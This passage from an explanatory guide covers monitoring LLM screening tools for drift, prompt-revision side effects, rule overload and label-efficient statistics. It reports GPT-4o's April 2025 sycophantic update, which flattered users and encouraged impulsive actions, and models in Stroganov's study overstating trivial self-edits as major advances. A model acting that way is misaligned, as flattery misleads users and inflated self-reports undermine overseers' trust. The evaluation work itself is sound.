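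Palla and colleagues also worry that policy experts will start to favour rules that a model can follow easily. A journal might replace "the data must be available to any reader who needs them" with "the statement must contain a link". The tool and the reviewers would both give more consistent verdicts, but authors could satisfy the new rule with a link to a page that gives readers no data. The standard would have changed because the guidance was reworded to suit the tool's limits, even though no individual reviewer had drifted.

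Agreement between the tool and the reviewers can't reveal such a change. Suppose a journal requires open data and gives its reviewers and its tool the same guidance. In January, the tool and independent reviewers both judge 200 manuscripts. Over the next few months, the text gains three exceptions for data available on request:

- In February, it allows this for patient records, which changes the verdict on nine of the 200 manuscripts.
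- In April, it allows it for commercially sensitive data, which changes six more.
- In May, it allows it whenever the authors give any reason, which changes another nine.

No single revision affects as many as 5% of the manuscripts. In June, the reviewers and the tool judge all 200 again, and no other verdicts have changed:

| Verdict on the same 200 manuscripts | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Breach, according to both | 60 | 36 |
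| Acceptable, according to both | 124 | 148 |
| Breach, according to the tool only | 10 | 10 |
| Breach, according to the reviewers only | 6 | 6 |
| Agreement | 184 (92%) | 184 (92%) |

The tool and the reviewers agree on 92% of manuscripts in both January and June. Kappa falls only from 0.82 to 0.77, a drop few teams would investigate. But the reviewers found 66 breaches in January and 42 in June, so they now accept more than a third of what they originally called breaches. The tool's June verdicts match the reviewers' January labels on only 160 of the 200 manuscripts (80%), which makes the change obvious.

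Comparing reviewers with each other wouldn't help either. In the nine-month labelling project behind *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), a second person relabelled 10% of the tweets in each batch to make sure that the annotators' ideas of the categories weren't drifting apart. This was sensible, but it can't detect drift in the same direction by all the annotators, which is especially likely when reviewers follow the same revised text.

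### Telling learning from drift

The June standard may be better than the January one. The journal may have learned that hospitals can't publish patient records and that its old rule was turning away good research. The EvalGen participants also found real faults they hadn't thought of before they started grading. A team that treated every change as drift would keep its early mistakes.

To tell the two apart, the team needs to know whether somebody decided on the change. Each revision should come with a date, the approver's name, the reason, and a few examples of cases whose labels ought to change. Palla and colleagues suggest a similar record for prompts, which they call a "prompt genealogy". It would cover changes in formatting as well as wording, since both can affect the verdicts. They also point out that documenting every small edit takes a lot of work, while skipping some makes it hard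 to trace how enforcement has changed.

In the example, suppose the editor-in-chief approved the February exception after hearing from hospital researchers. That decision explains nine of the label changes. The other 15 come from the two exceptions that the person who maintains the prompt added after reviewers overrode a number of flags, and nobody asked the editor-in-chief about those. The editor-in-chief can now look at those 15 manuscripts and either adopt the exceptions or reverse them. Relabelling identifies the manuscripts to review, but it can't determine which standard is better.

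The team has to keep the January labels unchanged and hide them from the people who relabel the manuscripts. It should also mix the old manuscripts with current ones. Palla and colleagues note that relabelling all the old data after a revision is often impractical. Relabelling a sample takes much less time. At five minutes each, 200 manuscripts would take one reviewer about 17 hours.

Sometimes reviewers' standards shift more than the written guidance does. The team can check this by asking a few people who have read only the current guidance to label the same manuscripts. If they largely agree with the experienced reviewers, the change since January probably came from the guidance. If the experienced reviewers accept papers that the newcomers reject, the experienced reviewers' habits may have shifted, in which case reversing an edit to the guidance wouldn't restore the old standard. But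 the newcomers may just lack experience, so the two groups should discuss those papers before drawing a conclusion.

Reviewers will change some labels even when their standards stay the same. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers, had annotators label some items twice without telling them. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of 80 repeated items and another to 67. A few changed labels are therefore normal, and the direction of the changes matters more than their number. Random changes should go in both directions when the labels are evenly balanced, but all 24 changes at the invented journal went from breach to acceptable.

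That study also shows that a small sample can easily miss a shift. In papers from 2026, one annotator labelled 5.6% of the items in the first batch as annoying and 10.0% in the second, on a different day. Among the 80 repeated items, however, this annotator changed only two labels to "annoying" and none away from it, which could easily be chance. Even if every repeat had compared the first batch with the second, a rise of 4.4 points would have added only three or four "annoying" labels. A team can learn more from the same effort by relabelling old cases near the boundary, where a change in the standard is most likely to alter the label.

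## How can repeated fixes change the tool without anyone noticing?

The tool can change through a series of edits that each seemed reasonable at the time. A team usually checks whether an edit has fixed the errors that prompted it. That check doesn't cover the items the tool already handled well, or compare this month's tool with last year's.

### A fix for one task can damage another

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added sensible-sounding general advice to working prompts and measured the effect on three tasks. The model had to turn a text into a structured record that software can read, answer questions from supplied passages with citations, or follow exact instructions, mostly about format. Each task had 30 cases, and simple software checked the answers. These are the results for Qwen 2.5, one of the two models tested:

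| Cases passed | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Fuller set of instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured records (of 30) | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Answers with citations (of 30) | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Exact instructions (of 30) | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Total (of 90) | 50 | 48 | 65 |

The generic rules cut the citation score from 26 to 9, but the total fell only from 50 to 48 because the structured records improved so much. A team that looked only at the total would be more likely to release the fuller instructions by mistake, because they raised it to 65 even though the model failed ten more citation cases than before.

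The same generic rules slightly raised the citation score of the other model, Llama 3, from 19 to 22, so a side effect seen in one model is a poor guide to another. Commey also tried general guidance written to avoid contradicting each task's requirements. Citation scores still fell, from 26 to 21 for Qwen and from 19 to 16 for Llama, though differences that small could be due to chance.

Both models are small and old, and Commey ran them on a desktop computer. Larger models may be less sensitive. One person wrote the prompts, the cases and the checks. The citation check covered only whether the answer contained a citation marker and some expected words, not whether the source supported the answer. Still, a fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be due to chance, even with 30 cases.

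Spotify's tests of reworded policies showed that edits meant only to tidy the wording can also have side effects. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared logically related instructions that asked for an exact count. One wording that used "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with a positive wording, while another "avoid" wording made little difference. Mentioning the target later in a positive instruction lowered compliance by 18.2 points across nine models.

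### Fitting the tool to recent errors

A revision can also work well on the items that prompted it and badly on later ones. Kleinkop and colleagues measured this with PromptOps, their system for revising a judge's prompt as feedback arrives. People rated shop-assistant conversations from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and the judge predicted the average human rating of each turn. Its error was the average distance between its prediction and that rating.

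The researchers changed the mix of ratings abruptly after turn 214 of each 500-turn stream. The system revised the prompt on a fixed schedule, after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, so the shift fell between the fourth and fifth revisions.

One revision method, Rubric Synthesis, changes only the scoring rubric. A stronger model reads recent cases and writes 12 candidate rubrics, six from scratch and six by editing the current one. The system tests all 12 and the existing prompt on the same small set of cases and keeps the best. By default, the stronger model works from the cases that arrived since the last revision, and the system tests the candidates on the cases from the revision before that, so older cases have no direct effect.

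With GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the judge, one version of this method gave these results:

| Turns | Stage | Average error | Compared with the unrevised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164–214 | After four revisions | 0.37 | 58% better |
| 215–265 | Just after the shift | 0.66 | 12% worse |
| 266–417 | After the next revision | 0.69 | 11% better |
| 418–500 | After the final revision | 0.52 | 25% better |

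The revised prompt went from 58% better than the unrevised prompt to 12% worse partly because its own error nearly doubled. The figures also imply that the unrevised prompt's error fell from almost 0.9 to about 0.6, because that prompt happened to suit the new mix better. After the next revision, the judge again did better than the unrevised prompt, but the judge's own error had not fallen. It fell after the final revision, but stayed above its level before the shift.

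Other methods held up better. With Gemma 4, an open Google model, a method that changes only the examples in the prompt was 32% to 40% better than the unrevised prompt in every period. A version of Rubric Synthesis went from 59% better to 11% worse. For both judge models, the method with the biggest advantage before the shift was the worst just after it. A team that chooses a method by its results on recent items could therefore pick the one most likely to fail when the items change.

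Kleinkop and colleagues think the pattern fits a prompt that has become specialised to earlier feedback, but they say their experiments don't establish overfitting as the cause. These figures are also medians of only three streams. The explanation is still plausible because the method discards older cases. If a journal's recent overrides all concern theoretical papers, rewriting the rubric to satisfy them would push the agreement figures higher than ever, but the rubric might do badly once the journal opens a clinical section.

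The timing of revisions also mattered. In a smaller experiment, the researchers dropped the fixed schedule and revised the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 or 50 rated turns passed a limit. Rubric Synthesis's overall error was 0.53 on the fixed schedule, 0.47 with the most responsive setting (20 turns and the lower of two limits) and 0.56 with the least responsive. The optimiser GEPA also did best with the most responsive setting, at 0.49, but the size of its gain is unclear because the paper gives its error on the fixed schedule as 0.55 in one place and 0.59 in another.

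These results assume that every turn immediately gets an accurate human rating, but the invented organisation's blind reviewers judge only about 75 flagged items a month. Collecting 20 labels would take eight days, and a few wrong ones could trigger a revision that builds the reviewers' mistakes into the tool. More responsive settings also lead to more revisions, each of which could have side effects. Revising quickly seems sensible only where accurate labels are available soon after each turn.

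### Rewriting can lose detail

When a model revises a prompt, it often rewrites the whole text, including parts that nobody wanted to change. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme result they call context collapse. An AI agent was working through AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email. The agent kept notes on what it had learned, and a model rewrote all of them after each step.

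At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

This is a single case study of one method, and few screening prompts are close to 18,000 tokens long. Anyone who looked at the prompt's length would also notice a collapse that large. The loss of one clause is harder to spot. The journal's exemption for papers without data doesn't cover simulations, and a rewrite could drop that exception while making the prompt shorter and clearer. The mistake would surface only if an audit happened to include a simulation paper that the tool had wrongly passed.

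Zhang and colleagues address this by storing the notes as separate entries, each with an identifier and counters for how often it has helped or misled the agent. A model proposes a few new or corrected entries, and ordinary software merges them into the list, so the model never rewrites the rest. Another step removes near-duplicates.

When the researchers tested their system on one part of AppWorld, the agent completed 63.7% of tasks without notes, 67.3% with notes that a model rewrote in full, and 76.2% with notes that the model edited entry by entry. Most of the improvement therefore depended on how the system stored what it had learned. A screening team can get a similar benefit by numbering the exceptions in its prompt and changing only specified exceptions in each revision, much as eBay's system replaced one category of instructions at a time.

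Incremental edits don't protect against bad feedback. In a test on labelling terms in financial documents, the system updated its notes after every case. Accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when the system had access to the correct answers, but fell to 67.3% when it relied on its own assessments. In another test on the same task, researchers inserted harmful lessons into the notes. Adding one harmful lesson every five steps lowered accuracy from 78.3% to only 76.1%, but adding one at every step lowered it to 66.7%, below the result without notes. An occasional wrong override in a screening log may therefore do little damage. Reviewers who keep deferring to the tool on the same kind of item are a more serious problem, because their mistakes all reinforce the same error.

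### Too many rules to follow

A prompt keeps growing if a team adds fixes and never removes any. Two exceptions a month add up to 48 after two years, and the model may not follow them all.

*Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored a large set of model outputs published in 2025. Each output was a business report that had to include between 10 and 500 given words, with a separate instruction for each word. Across 24 model configurations, models followed 92% to 100% of the instructions when there were 10, but only 7% to 69% when there were 500.

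Hardly any screening prompts contain 500 rules, but compliance can fall with far fewer. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found a distinct drop for nearly all models when a prompt had more than 15 constraints. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including the fairly recent Claude Sonnet 5, with 10 to 160 rules covering things like length, required words and paragraph count. By 80 rules, no model produced an answer that followed them all. Changing the layout of the rules didn't help, and moving them between the system prompt and the user's message helped some models but hurt others. The study is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

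A tool that never gives a perfect answer may still follow each of its rules most of the time. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all of 10 rules in 60% of answers and all of 80 rules in fewer than 2%. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found a milder version of this pattern. As instructions were added, the share of answers that met every one fell steadily, even where models still followed most of them.

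Kutomanov's (2026) research review, *Instruction Capacity*, reports that when a model is given very many instructions, most errors are omissions. These are easy to overlook because a model that ignores an exception still returns an ordinary-looking verdict. Having another model check the answers may not reveal the problem. According to Kutomanov, *When Instructions Multiply* compared two ways of checking answers to prompts with ten instructions. A judge model found that 66% of the answers met all ten, whereas ordinary software found that only 21% did.

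Part of the decline comes from rules that conflict. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found that pairs of instructions conflicted more, on average, in larger sets. The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of rules, from 45 pairs among 10 rules to 780 among 40. At the journal, a newer rule might accept a data statement in the supplement while an older one requires it in the article. Each rule makes sense alone, and the person who added the newer one may never have read the older one.

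A rule's position in the list can also affect whether a model follows it. In the experiment with business reports, models given 150 to 200 instructions broke the later ones more often than the earlier ones. But *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* found that Claude and Gemini models followed later constraints better than earlier ones. If a team adds each new exception at the end of the list, switching models might therefore change which exceptions the tool ignores.

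These experiments are an imperfect guide to screening. Most of their instructions apply to every answer, whereas an exception for theoretical papers matters only for theoretical papers. Kutomanov's measurements suggest this makes a difference. When GPT-4o mini replaced words in a meaningless text according to a list of rules, it could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% of replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. That model is small and old, so a team shouldn't use either number as a limit for its own prompt. On the other hand, including a given word is far easier than deciding whether an ethics approval covers the right study. There seems to be no published measurement of how many exceptions a screening prompt can hold, so a team that wants to know has to test its own.

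### Revisions that improve nothing

Some revisions neither help nor harm but still get counted as improvements. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models tools for rewriting their own system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. A model could draft a new prompt, try it in test conversations, and then either adopt it or signal that it had finished revising. One set of runs instructed the models to become better without defining "better".

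The models often described trivial edits as major advances. GPT-4o produced 101 versions in one run without declaring that it was finished. Its fiftieth version kept the same eight sections and mostly swapped adjectives and headings, such as "Pioneering" for "Innovative", but GPT-4o claimed a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 added "health literacy" to a list and called the result a genuine step forward.

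Stroganov then checked a sample of the adopted revisions. For each one, the model answered one of its own test questions twice, once with the old prompt and once with the new. A judge compared the two answers without knowing which was which, then compared them again in the opposite order. A preference counted only if it was the same both times.

| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
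|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

None of GPT-4o's 20 sampled revisions made a detectable difference. GPT-5.1's revisions more often made the answers worse, apparently because its prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400 and its answers became wordier and less concrete. The Claude models stopped after a few revisions, and most of their gains came from the first, which added a prompt where there had been none.

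The judge was always the same model that had written the prompts, so it might have missed differences that a person would see. The models also had no labelled cases and no external goal, and all of them are now old. A screening team with reliable labels is in a much better position, but it can still fail to consider that an apparent improvement might be random variation. Stroganov searched 631 of the models' notes and explanations and found none that considered this possibility.

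Even a little random variation in the tool's verdicts can mislead a team. For example, a stored set might contain ten borderline cases on which the tool is right half the time, whatever the prompt, while its verdicts on all the other cases never change. If the team runs the old prompt and a new, equally good prompt once each, the new one will score higher 41% of the time. If the team tries five equally good new wordings, at least one will beat the old score 75% of the time, and the team will probably adopt it. Running each prompt several times would show that the scores overlap.

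An edit with no benefit can still do harm. It can change verdicts on borderline items, so that two similar manuscripts screened a week apart get different results. Any text it adds makes the prompt longer, and the team has another version to consider when it later tries to work out why the tool has changed.

### Small losses that add up

A team may test every update carefully and still let the tool decline. Suppose that it rejects any update that lowers sensitivity by more than 3 points compared with the version in use. Ten updates in a row each cost 1.5 points, so all ten pass:

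| Version | Sensitivity | Loss since the previous version | Loss since the original | Misses among 300 breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | | | 30 |
| Update 1 | 88.5% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | about 35 |
| Update 2 | 87% | 1.5 points | 3 points | 39 |
| Update 3 | 85.5% | 1.5 points | 4.5 points | about 44 |
| Update 10 | 75% | 1.5 points | 15 points | 75 |

By the tenth update, the tool misses a quarter of all breaches. In the earlier example with the same decline, the team never saw the misses because it read only the flagged items. Here the team measures sensitivity perfectly each time and applies its rule correctly. The rule fails because it lets each update lose up to 3 points from the previous version. If the team had compared each version with the original, it would have rejected the third update.

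Real measurements are imperfect, which makes each small drop harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 88.5% with separate samples, the team would need about 6,700 breaches for each version. The invented organisation receives 300 a month. Detecting the whole drop from 90% to 75% would take about 100 breaches per version. Running both versions on the same stored cases requires fewer breaches, but the small drop is still much harder to detect than the large one.

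The calculation assumes that every update moves sensitivity in the same direction. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower it by 1.5 points, ten updates would typically leave the tool within about 5 points of where it started. But a log full of false flags pushes most fixes towards leniency, so screening teams have reason to expect a consistent direction. The team may also tune the tool to a test set it keeps reusing, which would make the measured loss smaller than the real one.

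Speed, cost and precision can all improve while sensitivity falls, so people checking a dashboard of recent changes may see only improvements. Each approval record will also show, accurately, that the update fixed the errors it was meant to fix and that the loss of sensitivity was within the limit.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Several of these problems occurred together in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained the failure in a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

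OpenAI's update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Testing each change separately can't rule out this kind of combined effect.

One of the changes added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI still considered this feedback useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. The company believed the changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

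OpenAI's standard tests of the new version generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the version because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

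The comparison between chatbots and screening tools is limited. OpenAI retrained the model itself, while most screening teams edit the text around a model. Chatbot users also rate answers by whether they like them, whereas reviewers are supposed to apply a written standard. Appeals do resemble the thumbs-down button, though, and authors nearly always use them to ask for more leniency. Reviewers with a long queue may also welcome an update that sends them fewer flags, whether or not the missing flags were false.

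The largest difference may be how soon people notice the problem. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery in their own conversations, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A screening tool that has become too lenient produces a shorter queue and fewer complaints from authors, so the first visible sign of the problem could be a published article that should not have passed screening.

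## What should be measured each week, and how many human labels does it take?

The software can report some signals every week with almost no effort, but nearly all of them have several possible explanations. Sensitivity and specificity show directly how well the tool works, but measuring them takes far more human labels than most teams would expect.

### Signals that need no new labels

| Signal | What a change might mean |
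|---|---|
| Flag rate: the share of items that the tool flags | The tool has changed, or breaches have become more or less common |
| Override rate: the share of flags that reviewers reverse | The tool is flagging more acceptable items, breaches have become rarer, or reviewers have changed their standard |
| Mix of stated reasons | Someone edited the prompt, a new kind of item is arriving, or a new model words its reasons differently |
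| Repeat-run consistency: the share of items that get the same verdict twice | The model or its settings have changed, or more items are borderline |

These signals are more useful when the team breaks them down by category. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study for hospitals, tracked how often AI tools reported each kind of finding on chest X-rays. It adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences between patients could still affect the rates. Similarly, a journal's ethics flags would rise if it opened a clinical section, because its mix of submissions would change.

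A fixed limit on the override rate can be badly wrong for a particular tool. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) gives an override rate above 15% as an example of a trigger for formal review. Reviewers at the invented organisation rightly override 485 of 755 flags, or 64%, in an ordinary month, so that limit would put the tool under permanent review. A falling override rate doesn't necessarily mean the tool has improved, since reviewers may have started to defer to it.

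A change in a measure can also have more than one cause. At Netflix, Kong and colleagues treat a sustained drop in the share of first drafts that pass as a sign that the model writing them has got worse, but a stricter judge would produce the same drop. Repeat-run consistency doesn't show that a tool is right, because a tool that flags every theoretical paper by mistake will probably do so on the second run too.

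### A failing category can disappear in the average

Suppose the organisation could label every item, and compared the tool's sensitivity in January and June:

| Type of breach | Breaches each month | Caught in January | Caught in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data statement | 180 | 162 (90%) | 171 (95%) |
| Ethics approval | 90 | 81 (90%) | 84 (93%) |
| Late trial registration | 30 | 27 (90%) | 15 (50%) |
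| Total | 300 | 270 (90%) | 270 (90%) |

Overall sensitivity is 90% in both months, although the tool now misses half of the late registrations, the most serious type of breach. Small gains in the two larger categories offset the loss exactly.

Overall agreement can hide even more, because most items are acceptable. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used language models to look for faults in BLiMP, a test made of paired sentences, one grammatical and one not. The models agreed with a human majority on about 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But only 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, and the models found just 9% to 20% of those, while a single person found 47%.

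Adding more automatic checkers may not help. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), all 14 models tested as validators missed the same 26% of invalid labels. Human labels are therefore hard to avoid, and they have to cover each category that matters, because agreement between experts and models can vary widely. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which it ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 (weighted kappa) across 21 aspects.

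### How many labels does sensitivity take?

To estimate a proportion *p* to within *d* either way, with 95% confidence, a team needs roughly this many items:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 points, the team needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139, items that are in breach. If 3% of items are in breach, the team has to label about 4,600 random items to find that many, which takes about 390 hours at five minutes each.

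Researchers sometimes forget that last step. *Diagnostic accuracy of limited gastric biopsy strategies for detecting premalignant gastric lesions* had a planned sample of 278 patients, but it emerged during revision of the paper that the formula had been applied to all patients instead of those with lesions. The study needed 196 patients with lesions, or about 784 patients in total. It had 74 with lesions, so its margin of error was about 8 percentage points instead of 5.

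Specificity takes fewer labels to measure, because acceptable items are plentiful. The same formula gives 73 acceptable items to measure a specificity of 95% to within 5 points. However, 5 points of specificity is 485 false flags a month at the invented organisation. Narrowing the margin to 1 point takes about 1,800 acceptable items.

Sensitivity can't be measured precisely each week because the organisation receives only about 69 breaches in that time. Even if reviewers labelled all 2,300 of the week's items, the margin would be about 7 points. Over a month, they could reach a 5-point margin by reading all the flagged items and about 2,500 of the passed ones, provided that the audit sample drew heavily on items near the threshold. A less demanding routine might be to label 150 random items each week, which takes 12.5 hours, and pool them over a quarter. The pooled sample would contain about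 58 breaches and give a margin of about 8 points.

Detecting a change in sensitivity takes more labels than measuring it once, because both periods have sampling error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, a team needs about 200 items in breach from each period. The organisation takes nearly three weeks to receive that many breaches, and finding them by random sampling would mean labelling about 6,700 items per period.

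With 30 late registrations a month, collecting 200 would take almost seven months. But detecting a collapse from 90% to 50%, like the one in the table, takes only about 20 breaches per period, so the team can realistically monitor individual categories for collapses. A slow decline in a rare category may go undetected for a long time, whatever the team plots.

### Using a few human labels to correct many verdicts

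A team can combine the tool's verdicts on every item with a smaller number of human labels, usually to estimate the breach rate, which is the share of all items in breach. The flag rate is a poor estimate of the breach rate. For example, the invented tool flags 7.55% of items when only 3% are in breach.

The Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical testing, corrects the flag rate for the tool's known errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models:

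breach rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, this gives (0.0755 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0255 / 0.85 = 3%. The numerator subtracts the 5% of items that the tool would flag even if nothing were in breach, and the denominator allows for the breaches it misses.

Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when breaches become more or less common, as long as the tool's error rates stay the same. Suppose a team measures those rates in January and reuses them all year, but sensitivity falls to 75%. The flag rate drops to 7.1%, and the formula gives (0.071 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 2.5%. The team would conclude that authors were breaking the rules less often, when the tool was actually missing more breaches.

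An unnoticed change in specificity distorts the result even more. If specificity falls from 95% to 94%, the corrected rate rises from 3% to 4.1%, because acceptable items far outnumber breaches.

Old error rates can also reverse the result of a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions, using a judge that was much more accurate on one model's answers than on the other's. Correcting both scores with shared error rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A screening team risks the same error when it compares two months using one old set of error rates, especially if the mix of items has changed.

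Prediction-powered inference avoids this by using fresh labels each time. Reviewers label a random sample of the month's items, and the team measures how far the tool's flag rate differs from the human breach rate in that sample. It then removes that difference from the flag rate for the rest. A refinement called PPI++ corrects less aggressively when the tool is a poor guide to the human labels:

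breach rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the rest − flag rate in the sample)

Suppose the true breach rate is 3%, but reviewers label 300 random items and find 12 in breach, or 4%. The tool flagged 10% of these items but only 7.5% of the rest, so the sample probably contains more breaches than usual by chance. The correction subtracts this 2.5-point gap, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reviewers' 4%. The original method sets λ to 1, which gives 4% − 2.5% = 1.5%. This is a large overcorrection because most flags are false. The best λ for this tool is about 0.34, which gives 4% − 0.34 × 2.5% = 3.15%.

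Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the error of each method. Applying their formulas to the invented tool, with random human labels and a practically unlimited supply of verdicts, gives the number of labels needed to estimate the breach rate to within 1 point:

| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | about 1,120 |
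| Rogan–Gladen | about 2,600 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | about 1,900 |
| PPI++ | about 780 |

Two of the three corrections do worse than ignoring the tool, because breaches are rare and the tool raises many false flags, whose number the team has to estimate. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested seven judge models on human preferences between chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen approach to beat human labels alone, though one was on an easier dataset. The Rogan–Gladen formula's advantage is that a team can reuse old labels, but reusing them can also make its estimates wrong.

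Even PPI++ only stretches the labels so far. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels a combined sample is worth:

effective labels = human labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels / all items))

Here ρ is the correlation between the tool's verdicts and the human labels. For the invented tool, ρ² is about 0.30, so 300 human labels among 10,000 items are equivalent to about 424 human labels alone. In Kim's example, 65 human labels and 2,000 machine ratings are equivalent to 200 human labels, but this assumes a ρ² of 0.70. With a ρ² of 0.30, the team would need at least 140 human labels to match 200, however many verdicts it added. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using for this purpose.

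The labelled items must be a random sample that the team has not used to revise the prompt. Arawjo suggests at least 30 labels for each condition, but at a breach rate of 3%, a sample of 30 would contain about one breach.

The correction is needed even when agreement is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations, analyses using the raw verdicts of a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced a false finding about 37% of the time. A good estimate of the breach rate can also leave sensitivity uncertain. If reviewers have confirmed 270 breaches and the estimated total is 300, give or take 100, sensitivity could be anywhere from 68% to 100%.

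Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, runs a system of this kind every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that goes to content breaching a policy. A language model labels tens of thousands of sampled items, and people check a random subsample to track its errors. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It corrects the rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula once the share of acceptable items wrongly labelled reaches about a tenth of the measured breach rate, or once the gap between model and human labels is almost as large as the changes it wants to detect.

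Pinterest's first rule would always require the invented organisation to make a correction, because 5% is two thirds of 7.55%. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest expects to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% relative to the usual level. The company keeps the rates confidential, so outsiders can't check their accuracy. Dobi and colleagues also found that doubtful labelling decisions and changes in topic, which a larger sample wouldn't fix, often contributed more to daily swings than sampling error did.

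### Telling a real change from noise

Every weekly figure varies a little by chance. If a team tests for a change each week at the usual 5% level, and nothing changes all year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. A team that tests four categories this way can expect about ten false alarms a year, and people will soon stop investigating alarms.

A control chart sets a stricter limit. The team plots the figure each week against a centre line at its usual level, with a limit on either side. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the common choice of placing the limits three standard deviations from the centre line, a range that contains 99.73% of ordinary values if they follow a bell curve. The chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks is then about 13%.

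However, the chart is slow to detect small changes. The invented tool's weekly flag rate has a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, so its limits are 5.9% and 9.2%. When sensitivity falls to 75%, the flag rate drops only to 7.1%, and the chart would take more than a year, on average, to raise an alarm.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at finding small changes that last. It adds up each week's shortfall from the usual level, less an allowance for ordinary variation, and never goes below zero:

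new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + shortfall − allowance)

If the shortfalls in three successive weeks are 1.2, 0.3 and 0.9 standard deviations, and the allowance is 0.4, the score starts at 0 and moves to 0.8, then 0.7, then 1.2. With an alarm at 5, the chart would detect the drop to 7.1% in about 12 weeks on average, and false alarms would be about eight years apart.

These figures assume that the flag rate varies from week to week only by chance. If it also varies with topics and seasons, as at Pinterest, the team should calculate the standard deviation from past weeks' flag rates. This widens the limits and slows detection.

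Tracking misses with a CUSUM is more useful than tracking the flag rate, which also falls when breaches become rarer. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applies a CUSUM to a model's sensitivity within groups of patients. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes a version for surgical results that updates the score after every case. If the team wanted to distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 25%, each missed breach in a random audit would add 0.92 to the score and each caught breach would subtract 0.18. Three misses among ten breaches would raise the score by about 1.5. The team doesn't have to wait for enough breaches to calculate a weekly percentage, but the chart is still slow to show a change when breaches are rare.

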